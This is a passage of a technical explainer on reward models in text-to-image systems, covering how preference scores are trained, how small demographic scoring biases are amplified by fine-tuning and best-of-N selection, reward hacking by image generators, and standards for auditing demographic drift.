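# Biases and blind spots of reward models in text-to-image generation, and how to audit them

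## What reward models do in text-to-image systems

A text-to-image system turns a written prompt into an image. Developers commonly pair the image generator with a reward model, a learned function that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single score as a stand-in for quality. They use the score to choose training images, tune the generator, pick or improve individual images, and compare generators.

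In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "a photo of a doctor", which names no race or gender. They searched for starting points from which a generator given that prompt would produce, for example, an Asian woman. They then adjusted the starting point step by step to raise the picture's score on a reward model, without changing the prompt or the generator. In some of the resulting pictures the doctor looked like a different person, and a face that had looked Asian or Black now looked White, whereas a user who presses an "enhance" button expects a better picture of the same person.

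### The generator, its prompt and its noise

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe two processes that run in opposite directions: one gradually turns data into noise, and the other, which the model has to learn, turns noise back into data. In the version that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, set out, the first process is a simple blend:

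noisy image = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy image, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new image, the software draws random noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0.

For a given generator, the prompt and the initial noise together determine the image, provided the software adds no further randomness during generation. A prompt that asks for a doctor doesn't specify the doctor's face, age or clothes. The noise determines these, so changing only the noise can change who appears. The generator before anyone applies a reward is called the base model.

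### How a preference model learns from pairs

Many reward models compare images with text using CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Each network outputs an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Training moves the embeddings of a matching image and text closer together than those of mismatched ones. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

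A human preference model is a reward model that learns from people's choices. Each training example holds a prompt, two images made from it, and a label for the image somebody preferred. The model gives image A a score a and image B a score b, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Training minimises the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the image the person chose. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this loss to train their model in *ImageReward*. Their annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and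 a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A raw score therefore has no natural zero, and scores from two reward models are not on the same scale. The label records which image won, but not why. If people tend to choose sharper pictures, and the sharper pictures in the data happen to show younger faces, training can raise the score for both sharpness and younger faces.

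This training method has variants. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) allows ties, for which the target probability is one half for each image. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) has the model output a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, and averages the formula over both spreads so that pairs on which annotators might disagree distort training less. Xu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen image models, compared pairwise training with a pointwise method, in which annotators give each image a mark from 1 to 5 and the model learns to predict the mark. They judged the pointwise reward better based on the images it led to. Some of the difference may come from the annotators' instructions, which put match to the prompt first in the pairwise task but covered only quality and fidelity in the pointwise one.

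None of these models predicts taste very reliably. On held-out choices from the Pick-a-Pic data, Kirstain and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.5% for their own PickScore, 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing, under a scoring rule that gave half a point for some ties. The human judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they had to guess which images strangers had preferred.

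### The main reward models

Some reward models measure only the match between image and text. The plain CLIP score is the cosine similarity just described. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP's text network can treat a sentence as a bag of words and confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The paper's alternative, VQAScore, is the probability that a model that answers questions about images gives to "Yes" when asked "Does this figure show …?"

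The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores an image without using the prompt. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted it to ratings that people gave when asked how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's image embedding. More complex versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the linear one because its top-ranked pictures looked best to the team.

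PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series learn from people's choices between images and give each image one overall score. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and HPSv2.1 is a later version. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected that you can't tell from a single score what people were judging. Their model, MPS, can give an image separate scores for aesthetics, detail, match to the text and overall quality.

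Recent reward models mostly build on vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained one on votes from Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of competing models. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, built a model that generates a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, then scores two candidate images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores. *PromptEcho* (2026) uses no preference data and computes its reward directly from an existing vision-language model's cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

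| Reward model | Built on | Data behind it | Takes the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | Yes |
| VQAScore | Visual question-answering model | Questions and answers about images | Yes |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor V2 | CLIP | Ratings of photographs, logos and synthetic images | No |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices by users of a web app | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text model | 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators | Yes |
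| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices by contracted annotators | Yes |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 image pairs, judged on four dimensions | Yes |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | Yes |
| Arena reward | Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model | About 5 million votes | Yes |

### Where a reward enters the system

Reward models are first used to filter the training data. Schuhmann's team scored the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. About 600 million, roughly a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion V1 trained on that subset. Only 12 million scored 6 or higher. Filtering can also pass one reward model's preferences on to the next. Ma and colleagues kept only the top 10% of real photographs in each category by aesthetic score when they gathered the HPSv3 data.

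Fine-tuning changes the generator itself. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual objective for reinforcement learning, which is to raise the expected reward while a penalty keeps the tuned model close to a reference copy. One common method is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each image receives an advantage:

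advantage = (its score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes images with a positive advantage more likely. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a consistent gap between two kinds of image affects training even when their raw scores are close.

ReFL, an older method from the ImageReward paper, uses the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the score most. Xu and colleagues ran the generator to a random step between 30 and 40 out of 40, predicted the finished picture from there, and used the gradient to update the generator's weights. They chose late steps because the scores of unfinished pictures did not reliably separate good from bad before step 30. A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), tunes the generator on chosen and rejected images without an explicit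 reward model. Any bias in the choices can then reach the generator, and an auditor has no reward model scores to inspect.

Developers can also use rewards to tune components other than the generator. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt enhancer, a language model that expands a user's short prompt before it reaches the generator. The Qwen team trained it with rewards for the images that its rewritten prompts produced. The enhancer may therefore expand "a photo of a doctor" into a paragraph with details that a reward helped to select.

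A reward model can also be used at generation time, without changing the generator's weights. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The ImageReward paper shows images selected from sets of 64. Kirstain and colleagues generated candidates by varying the noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human raters favoured PickScore's selection over the unselected output 71.4% of the time.

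Noise optimisation goes further than choosing among finished images. It adjusts the random input of a fixed generator until the image scores higher, and this is what happened to the doctor. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, a method for generators that produce an image in one step:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × reward(image, prompt)]

The step size is η, K is a regularising term on the noise, and λ is the weight on the reward. With a negative λ, the same procedure lowers the score. All these practices, from fine-tuning to selection, are forms of reward-guided generation.

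The last use is evaluation. Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators, and the average ImageReward score put them in the same order. FID, an older measure that compares generated images with real ones, gave an order almost unrelated to the human ranking. Results like this made preference scores popular as benchmarks. A preference score is much weaker evidence when the generator was tuned to raise that same score. A held-out reward model, one not used in tuning, is a better check, though two reward models that both started from CLIP and learned from similar human choices may well share faults.

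### What recent image models report using

Large developers tend to train their own reward models. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), on ByteDance's bilingual model, reports several reward models and annotation for prompt match, aesthetics and text rendering. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO followed by a smaller round of GRPO with a reward model. *Z-Image* (2025) describes the same order, after a stage of reward annotation and training. The Qwen-Image-2.0 team used three rewards for text-to-image generation, one each for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits. The model's main report describes the portrait reward in terms of anatomy, facial proportion, and skin and hair texture. The later report by Xu and colleagues adds "facial attractiveness" and describes annotation meant to capture "the standards of human beauty".

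Published training methods rely on the public scores. *DreamLite* (2026), a paper on a small on-device model, describes ImageReward, HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore as common targets for tuning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists HPSv2.1 and CLIP among the rewards in two recent methods, DanceGRPO and AR-GRPO, and PickScore in a third, Flow-GRPO.

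Reward models are now often combined with vision-language models. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) supplements PickScore with a vision-language model's assessment of whether the image matches its caption. Ban and colleagues tuned two strong generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, with a preference reward (PickScore or the Arena model) and checklists of yes/no questions about each prompt.

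An auditor can download PickScore and test it directly. When a product is tuned on a private reward model, an outsider usually can't test that model without the developer's help and has to work from the images the product generates.

### Reward bias, blind spots and reward hacking

Reward bias is a systematic difference in score caused by an attribute that the prompt did not ask for and that is not part of image quality. For example, suppose pairs of photos show doctors with the same pose, lighting and sharpness but different perceived races. If the reward model regularly scores the White-looking doctor higher for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", it is biased.

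A blind spot is a defect or quality that people notice but the reward model does not score correctly. Hong and colleagues show pictures with duplicated limbs, misshapen tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head, all from generators that had learned to earn high rewards. A biased score, by contrast, responds to something it should ignore. An auditor tests for bias by changing the person in the image while holding quality steady, and for a blind spot by changing only the defect.

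Whether a difference in scores is intended behaviour or a bias depends on what counts as quality, and developers define quality differently. If a portrait reward model targets attractiveness, it is meant to score prettier faces higher. Someone who thinks looks are irrelevant to the quality of "a photo of a doctor" would call the same difference a bias. An auditor needs the developer's definition of quality before testing, and may have grounds to dispute it.

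Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises but what it was meant to measure doesn't improve to match, or gets worse. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. Blind spots make this possible because a generator can raise its score while accumulating defects that the reward model doesn't penalize.

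Reward bias can affect images without any hacking. Optimisation may make the picture of the doctor sharper and better lit, as intended, but also change the person shown. Demographic drift is a change in perceived race or gender that optimisation causes and the prompt did not request. A reviewer who checks only image quality will miss it.

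## How a small scoring bias becomes a large change in the images

A bias that looks negligible in a reward model's scores can change who appears in most of the pictures. The size of the change depends on the gap in scores and on how hard the developer optimises. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the change for fine-tuning with a penalty and for best-of-N selection.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty

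Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, write out the standard objective for tuning a text-to-image model on a reward. With the signs turned round, the aim is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, base model)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. It is the average of log(p / p_base) over the tuned model's images, where p and p_base are the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to an image. β sets the strength of the penalty.

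*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution in a few lines. A multiplier λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and setting the derivative for each image x to zero gives

reward(x) − β [log(p(x) / p_base(x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p_base(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total 1. This is exponential tilting: the base distribution stays, but each image gains or loses weight according to its score. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) states the same result for image generators and notes that a very large β gives back the base model. With β close to zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the output concentrates on the highest-scoring images that the base model can produce. Anything the base model never produces stays at zero.

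Now split the pictures for "a photo of a doctor" into two groups by perceived race. Suppose the scores in one group follow the same distribution as in the other, but shifted up by a constant D. When you divide one group's share by the other's, Z and everything the groups have in common cancel, which leaves

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(D / β)

Suppose a favoured group has a 60% share, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the score gap is 0.2. At β = 1, the odds are multiplied by 1.22 and the share rises to about 65%. With the same reward model and the same bias, but β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 7.39 and the share rises to about 92%.

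Only the ratio D/β matters, so you can't judge whether a gap of 0.2 is large without knowing the scale of the score. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo directly on HPS raised the average HPS score only from 0.286 to 0.299. A bias of 0.2 would be very large on that scale but modest for ImageReward, whose scores vary far more.

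The spread of scores matters too. Suppose two equally common groups have normally distributed scores with the same average but standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. At β = 0.1, the group with the wider spread ends up with 65% of the output, because the exponential weights the top scores so heavily. An auditor who compares only averages would miss this effect.

Real training only approximates the formula. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that adding the penalty to a diffusion model in the obvious way biases the result. It and *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) both explain that training produces the exact tilt only if the finished image is independent of the starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* uses a special noise schedule to make them independent. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) observes that early reward-tuning methods raised the reward without characterising the resulting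 distribution.

With a weak KL penalty, the range of outputs may well be narrower than the formula predicts, so the 92% in the example could be too low. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this happens in models that write token by token, because concentrating on a few valid outputs is easier to learn than the full tilted distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards fewer outputs to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

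GRPO divides scores by their group's standard deviation, so a bias of a given size shifts the advantages more when the group's scores are close together. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CLIP scores. Four images score 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and four others score 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. After rescaling, both sets have the same advantages, from −1.34 to 1.34. A demographic bias of 0.001 would equal about 0.09 standard deviations in the first set and 0.9 in the second.

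Sun and colleagues are mainly concerned with noise in such small differences. Much of that noise averages out because its direction changes from one group to the next, but a consistent bias pushes the same way every time. The bias has the most influence on prompts whose images are otherwise about equally good. Implementations differ, however. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so when a prompt's scores are nearly identical, its advantages stay small.

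### Selecting the best of N

Best-of-N selection has no β, and N sets the pressure instead. Suppose the base model draws two groups equally often, their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the averages differ by half a standard deviation. Let x be an image's score, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages. The chance that the image belongs to the favoured group is then

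1 / (1 + e^(−x/2))

The highest of N scores tends to rise with N, and this chance rises with it. Averaging over the distribution of the highest score gives these shares:

| Images generated (N) | Favoured group's share of the selected images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 64 | 77% |
| 256 | 81% |

The model is illustrative, and its half-standard-deviation gap is assumed rather than measured. In this model, a moderate N is enough to raise a 50% share to roughly 70%, and further increases in N have less and less effect. Under the same assumptions, fine-tuning with β equal to 0.56 standard deviations of the score would shift the shares about as much as N = 16.

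Actual scores may not be normally distributed. If a few images receive scores that are far too high, best-of-N selection will pick them when N is large. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports an argument from earlier work that such errors dominate the top scores and that a KL penalty can't eliminate them. Scores can also level off. When *Flash-BoN* (2026) used ImageReward to select images, the best candidate's average score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch, then barely changed for the rest of the 300-second budget. The selected images tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt, so most of the change came early in that case.

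### How a blind spot spreads

Suppose a reward model gives the same score to two images of a doctor that differ only in whether one hand has five fingers or six. The gap D is zero and exp(0) is 1, so tilting leaves six-fingered hands as common as before. They become more common only if they tend to appear with something else that raises the score.

Suppose 20% of the base model's pictures are vivid and the rest are plain. Hands are malformed in 30% of the vivid pictures and 5% of the plain ones, or 10% overall. The reward model scores vivid pictures 0.2 higher, and hands don't affect the score. At β = 0.1, the share of vivid pictures rises to 65% and the share with malformed hands rises to 21%. If the reward model also subtracted 0.2 for a malformed hand, the share with malformed hands would fall to about 3.5%.

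*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general hypothesis. A reward compresses many human criteria into one number, so very different outputs share a score, and optimisation moves towards whichever is easiest to produce. This would explain why careful anatomy disappears when the score doesn't reward it.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues fit the pattern. They tuned the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, on two rewards for prompt match, and on HPS combined with one of these. Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Structural defects appeared under every reward. But the experiments don't show that the defects came along with rewarded features, and they could also have arisen another way.

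*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* points out that in Flow-GRPO only a small part of each update raises the reward. The rest is random movement, so qualities that the reward doesn't measure can drift, and the paper found artefacts after long training. Defects can arise this way even if they are unrelated to anything the reward model scores highly.

### Selection, policy gradients and reward gradients

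Selection can only choose among images the base model has made. If a trait occurs in one base image per thousand, it can appear in at most 1.6% of best-of-16 outputs, because only 1.6% of sets of 16 contain it. Fine-tuning can exceed this limit, and under the tilting formula the same trait reaches half of all outputs when D/β is about 7.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this difference for wanted traits by comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a Flow-GRPO version tuned to draw the right objects, colours, counts and positions. On 398 new prompts, the base model needed about 7.5 images per prompt, with a perfect picker choosing the best, to match one image from the tuned model. With 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, but the base model solved half of those when given 1,024 tries. Tuning had mostly made rare successes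 frequent, and mathematically it could do the same for rare traits that are not successes.

Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO and the older DDPO, use only the reward model's score, while reward-gradient methods, such as ReFL, also use the gradient of that score with respect to the image. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced the reward-gradient method DRaFT, argues that reinforcement learning wastes useful information when this gradient is available.

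The gradient may also steer training towards images that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Tiny, invisible changes to a picture can change an image classifier's answer, and a reward model's gradient may point towards similar changes. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL quickly raised ImageReward scores while producing over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise, and illustrates this with examples. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) states that gradient methods carry a higher risk of reward hacking, but does not test this.

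Kim and Sim (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the sharpness of the reward, meaning how far the score drops after a small worst-case change to the image. Sharpness correlated negatively with scores on two held-out rewards, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This supports the idea that the generator was moving toward images whose high scores could be undone by small changes. But sharpness and the held-out scores may both have changed as training went on without being directly related, and the test included no policy-gradient method for comparison.

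Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the LAION aesthetic score on 40 animal prompts, with three random seeds, and used ImageReward as a check. For DDPO and DRaFT, they reported results from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation.

| Method | Use of the reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward (standard deviation) | Diversity (LPIPS) |
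|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 5.40 | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.65 |
| DDPO | Policy gradient | 6.83 | 0.27 (1.01) | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | Reward gradient | 7.22 | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.46 |
| DAS | Search during generation | 7.22 | 1.07 (0.03) | 0.65 |

DRaFT did slightly worse than DDPO on the check, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between seeds, and DRaFT had also raised the aesthetic score further. DAS, which doesn't change the generator's weights, reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT with no loss of ImageReward or diversity. In this experiment, whether a method changed the weights mattered much more than which gradient it used to change them.

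Many other comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods optimise at different speeds. On the generator FLUX, *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports noticeable changes within 30 steps of reward-gradient training, whereas GRPO needed more than 100. After the same number of steps, the gradient method has therefore optimised further. It is plausible that reward gradients exploit errors in the reward model more, but none of these studies has shown this at matched levels of reward. There is also evidence against it, since the finite-difference method, which estimates a gradient from pairs of similar images, produced fewer reward-hacking artefacts than Flow-GRPO.

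### Unbounded reward as a cause of hacking

Ba and colleagues blame the training target rather than the type of gradient. In their description, methods such as ReFL and DRaFT minimise

loss = C − weighted sum of rewards

where C is a single constant that serves as the upper bound for every prompt. Prompts actually have different ceilings. When the team generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the scores from ICT, a reward model from its earlier work, covered clearly different ranges. A shared target, they argue, pushes prompts with low ceilings beyond what any good picture can score, and the generator gets there with bad ones.

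The constant C can't have this effect because it doesn't depend on the image. Its gradient is therefore zero, and training proceeds identically whether C is 1 or 1,000. The loss has no stopping point, so it keeps pushing the score up for every prompt. This is a real danger, but it would exist even if all prompts had the same ceiling. The formal argument also asserts, without deriving it, that perceived quality collapses once the score passes the ceiling.

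Ba and colleagues tested two ways of giving each prompt its own ceiling. Images beat the base model's on all four of their reward models 13.7% of the time with the first and 10.8% with the second, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for four mixtures with a shared target. Images were worse on all four 3.5% and 6.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% to 3.7% for the mixtures. Separate ceilings alone therefore did little or made things worse.

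The full method did better, at 17.1% and 2.4%, and human raters chose its pictures over the base model's 76% of the time. But it also matches images to the best score combinations found for each prompt, searches for new targets during training, and drops reward models that GPT-4o flags as failing, so we can infer little from its success about which cause was responsible.

Some of the other results do not fit this explanation well. By the paper's definition, reward hacking requires a score above the ceiling. For one prompt, however, human experts judged that hacking of HPS began at step 200, even though the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. The paper also proposes that less accurate reward models are easier to hack, but HPS, which predicted human choices with 73% accuracy, was hacked at step 200, while CLIP, with 60% accuracy, was not hacked until step 600.

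GRPO offers a further check because, as *CANDOR* explains, it counts only score differences within a prompt, so different ceilings shouldn't matter much. Sun and colleagues still attribute a drop in FLUX's prompt-following score to reward hacking under a GRPO method. GRPO has no stopping point either, so the drop fits the simpler explanation that any imperfect score fails if optimisation goes on long enough.

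### What a neutral reward leaves in place

If a reward model scores two groups identically, D is zero and their odds don't change at any β. The same holds for best-of-N, because every candidate has an equal chance of being selected. So if a base model draws nine men for every woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", a neutral reward will keep that ratio, though the pictures may be sharper.

A reward model has to be neutral on each prompt, because opposite biases can cancel out in the average. If it scores men 0.2 higher than women as doctors and 0.2 lower as nurses, its average bias across the two prompts is zero. Optimizing for its score at β = 0.1, starting from equal shares of men and women, would still produce 88% men among the doctors and 12% among the nurses.

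A reward model that passes this test can still shift the shares indirectly. If the base model draws sharper pictures of White-looking doctors, a reward for sharpness raises their share, just as the reward for vivid pictures raised the number of malformed hands. Matched images with equal sharpness would show no gap, so an auditor also has to check how optimisation changes the generator's own output.

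Reducing the base model's skew requires a reward that depends on the demographic mix of the generated images. Hong and colleagues mention one attempt, a statistical-parity reward that scores the distribution of images instead of each image separately.

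## Planning the audit and choosing what to measure

Before generating any images, an auditor should settle where the reward acts, which harms to look for, what standard to apply and how many images the test needs. A standard picked after seeing the results is hard to defend, because the same images can pass one standard and fail another.

### Rewards, harms and access

The inventory lists every point at which a reward model affects the system. Suppose a developer filters training images with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, tunes the generator on PickScore and shows users whichever of four images ImageReward scores highest. Each of these reward models can change who appears in the images. For each one, the auditor records the exact version and how hard the developer optimised: β and the number of steps for fine-tuning, N for selection, or λ for noise optimisation. The inventory should also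 flag any reward model used for both tuning and benchmarking.

Each harm needs a different measure. Optimisation can make pictures more sexual than the user asked for, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it did so more for women, so the auditor needs a measure of nudity or exposed skin. It can also narrow the range of people shown, which the auditor can see only across a set of images. To detect stereotypes, the auditor needs separate results for each occupation. Optimisation can also override the prompt, for example by showing a White man when the user asks for a Latina pilot, so the auditor counts how often the requested attribute appears. If a benchmark ranks generators by a biased score, a generator can rise in the ranking by drawing more of the kinds of people who score higher, so the auditor compares the ranking with one made by people.

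Which of these tests are possible depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (querying the system and seeing its outputs), white-box access (weights, activations and gradients) and outside-the-box access (data, code, documentation and internal evaluations). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Black-box access is rather weak for auditing reward bias, since the outputs of a finished product don't reveal whether a skew came from the reward or was there before.

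| What the auditor can get | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Images from the finished product | Measuring who appears and how |
| Images from the base model as well | Measuring what optimisation changed |
| Reward scores for chosen images | Scoring matched images that differ in one attribute |
| Gradients or weights of the reward model and generator | Optimising the noise and watching what changes |
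| The ratings and the instructions to raters | Tracing a bias back to people's choices |
| Checkpoints saved during tuning | Finding when a shift began and whether it grows with the score |

### Four standards for judging a result

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fairness targets in the research literature into three families: equal shares for every group, shares that match real-world figures, and equal performance, meaning that the generator draws every group equally well. The first two are standards for who appears in the images. An auditor of a reward model also needs two standards for what the reward did: whether optimisation preserved the base model's shares, and whether the score is independent of the attribute.

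Equal shares are the simplest reference. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward-tuned video generators, uses them purely as a diagnostic. Its prompts specify only "a person", so a departure from equal shares shows which groups the model favours by default. The paper does not claim that the real world is or should be evenly split. Many other papers treat 50/50 as the goal without defending it. Smith and colleagues object that this ignores base rates and that a generator can reach 50/50 while serving one group badly. Equal shares can also conflict with accuracy. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites the controversy over Google's Gemini, where a push for equitable distributions led to inaccurate and offensive pictures.

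Labour or population statistics avoid that problem for ordinary occupations. *INFELM* (2025), a testing framework, measures the distance between a generator's shares and official statistics. Naik and Nushi, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points of US workforce figures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares racial shares with public demographic data and presents this as a way to audit without an implicit definition of fairness. But choosing a benchmark is a normative choice, as Smith and colleagues argue about both equal and proportional shares. The result also depends on the population chosen. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of generated faces, uses a global reference distribution, which would give a very different answer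 from US data.

Labour statistics have a further weakness when applied to reward models. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward scores tend to favour women in occupations where most workers are women, and men where most are men. A reward model could therefore push a generator towards the official figures because it has learned occupational stereotypes.

Testing whether an optimised model preserves the base model's shares isolates the effect of optimisation, since everything else stays the same. The test doesn't measure whether those shares are desirable, so an optimised model that keeps a heavy skew will pass and one that moves towards balance will fail.

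Abdel Magid and colleagues apply the standard that a reward model's score should not depend on demographic attributes unless the prompt specifies them. For "a photo of a female doctor", for example, a good reward model should score an image of a woman higher. Some prompts imply an attribute without naming it, such as "a photo of a medieval Japanese farmer", and the auditor should decide how to treat these before scoring anything.

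A hypothetical example shows how much an audit's conclusion depends on the standard used. Suppose a base model draws women in 30% of its pictures for "a photo of a doctor", and tuning raises this to 44%. In the country where the developer sells the product, 44% of doctors are women. On matched pairs of photos, the reward model gives men and women the same average score. The auditor tolerates a deviation of 5 percentage points.

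| Standard | Reference | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% women | 6 points away | Fail |
| Labour statistics | 44% women | No difference | Pass |
| Base model's shares | 30% women | 14 points away | Fail |
| Independence of score | Equal scores on matched pairs | No difference | Pass |

The results in the table are consistent with one another. The reward model may favour sharp pictures, and this base model may happen to draw women more sharply. The base model's shares are the best main comparison for an audit of the reward, because they show whether optimisation changed who appears. The score test then helps explain how that change happened. Distance from equal shares or labour statistics evaluates the whole product, so an auditor should report it separately.

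### Measures and their formulas

Cai and colleagues measure gender with a proportion score:

gender proportion score = (men − women) / (men + women)

The gender balance score runs from −1 (all women) through 0 (balance) to 1 (all men), and a score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. In the invented example, the base model scores (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.40 and the tuned model scores 0.12.

Scores with opposite signs cancel when you average them over prompts, so some auditors average the absolute values instead. This makes small samples look biased. A generator that draws men and women with equal probability will rarely produce ten of each in 20 images, and its average absolute score will be about 0.18. The effect is larger in *DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), which generated nine images per prompt and measured how far the shares were from uniform, on a scale where the maximum for gender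 is 0.5. A balanced generator would average about 0.14. The least skewed model in the study, minDALL-E, scored 0.198, so much of its apparent bias could be chance. An auditor who uses absolute values should report what a balanced generator would score with the same number of images.

For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues compare each group's share with an equal share:

deviation for a group = its share − 1 / number of groups

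Suppose 100 pictures of "a person" show 70 people who look White, 12 Black, 8 East Asian, 5 Indian, 3 Latino, 2 Middle Eastern and none Southeast Asian. With seven groups, an equal share is 0.143. A group's deviation is its actual share minus this equal share, so it is 0.557 for White and −0.143 for Southeast Asian, the lowest possible value.

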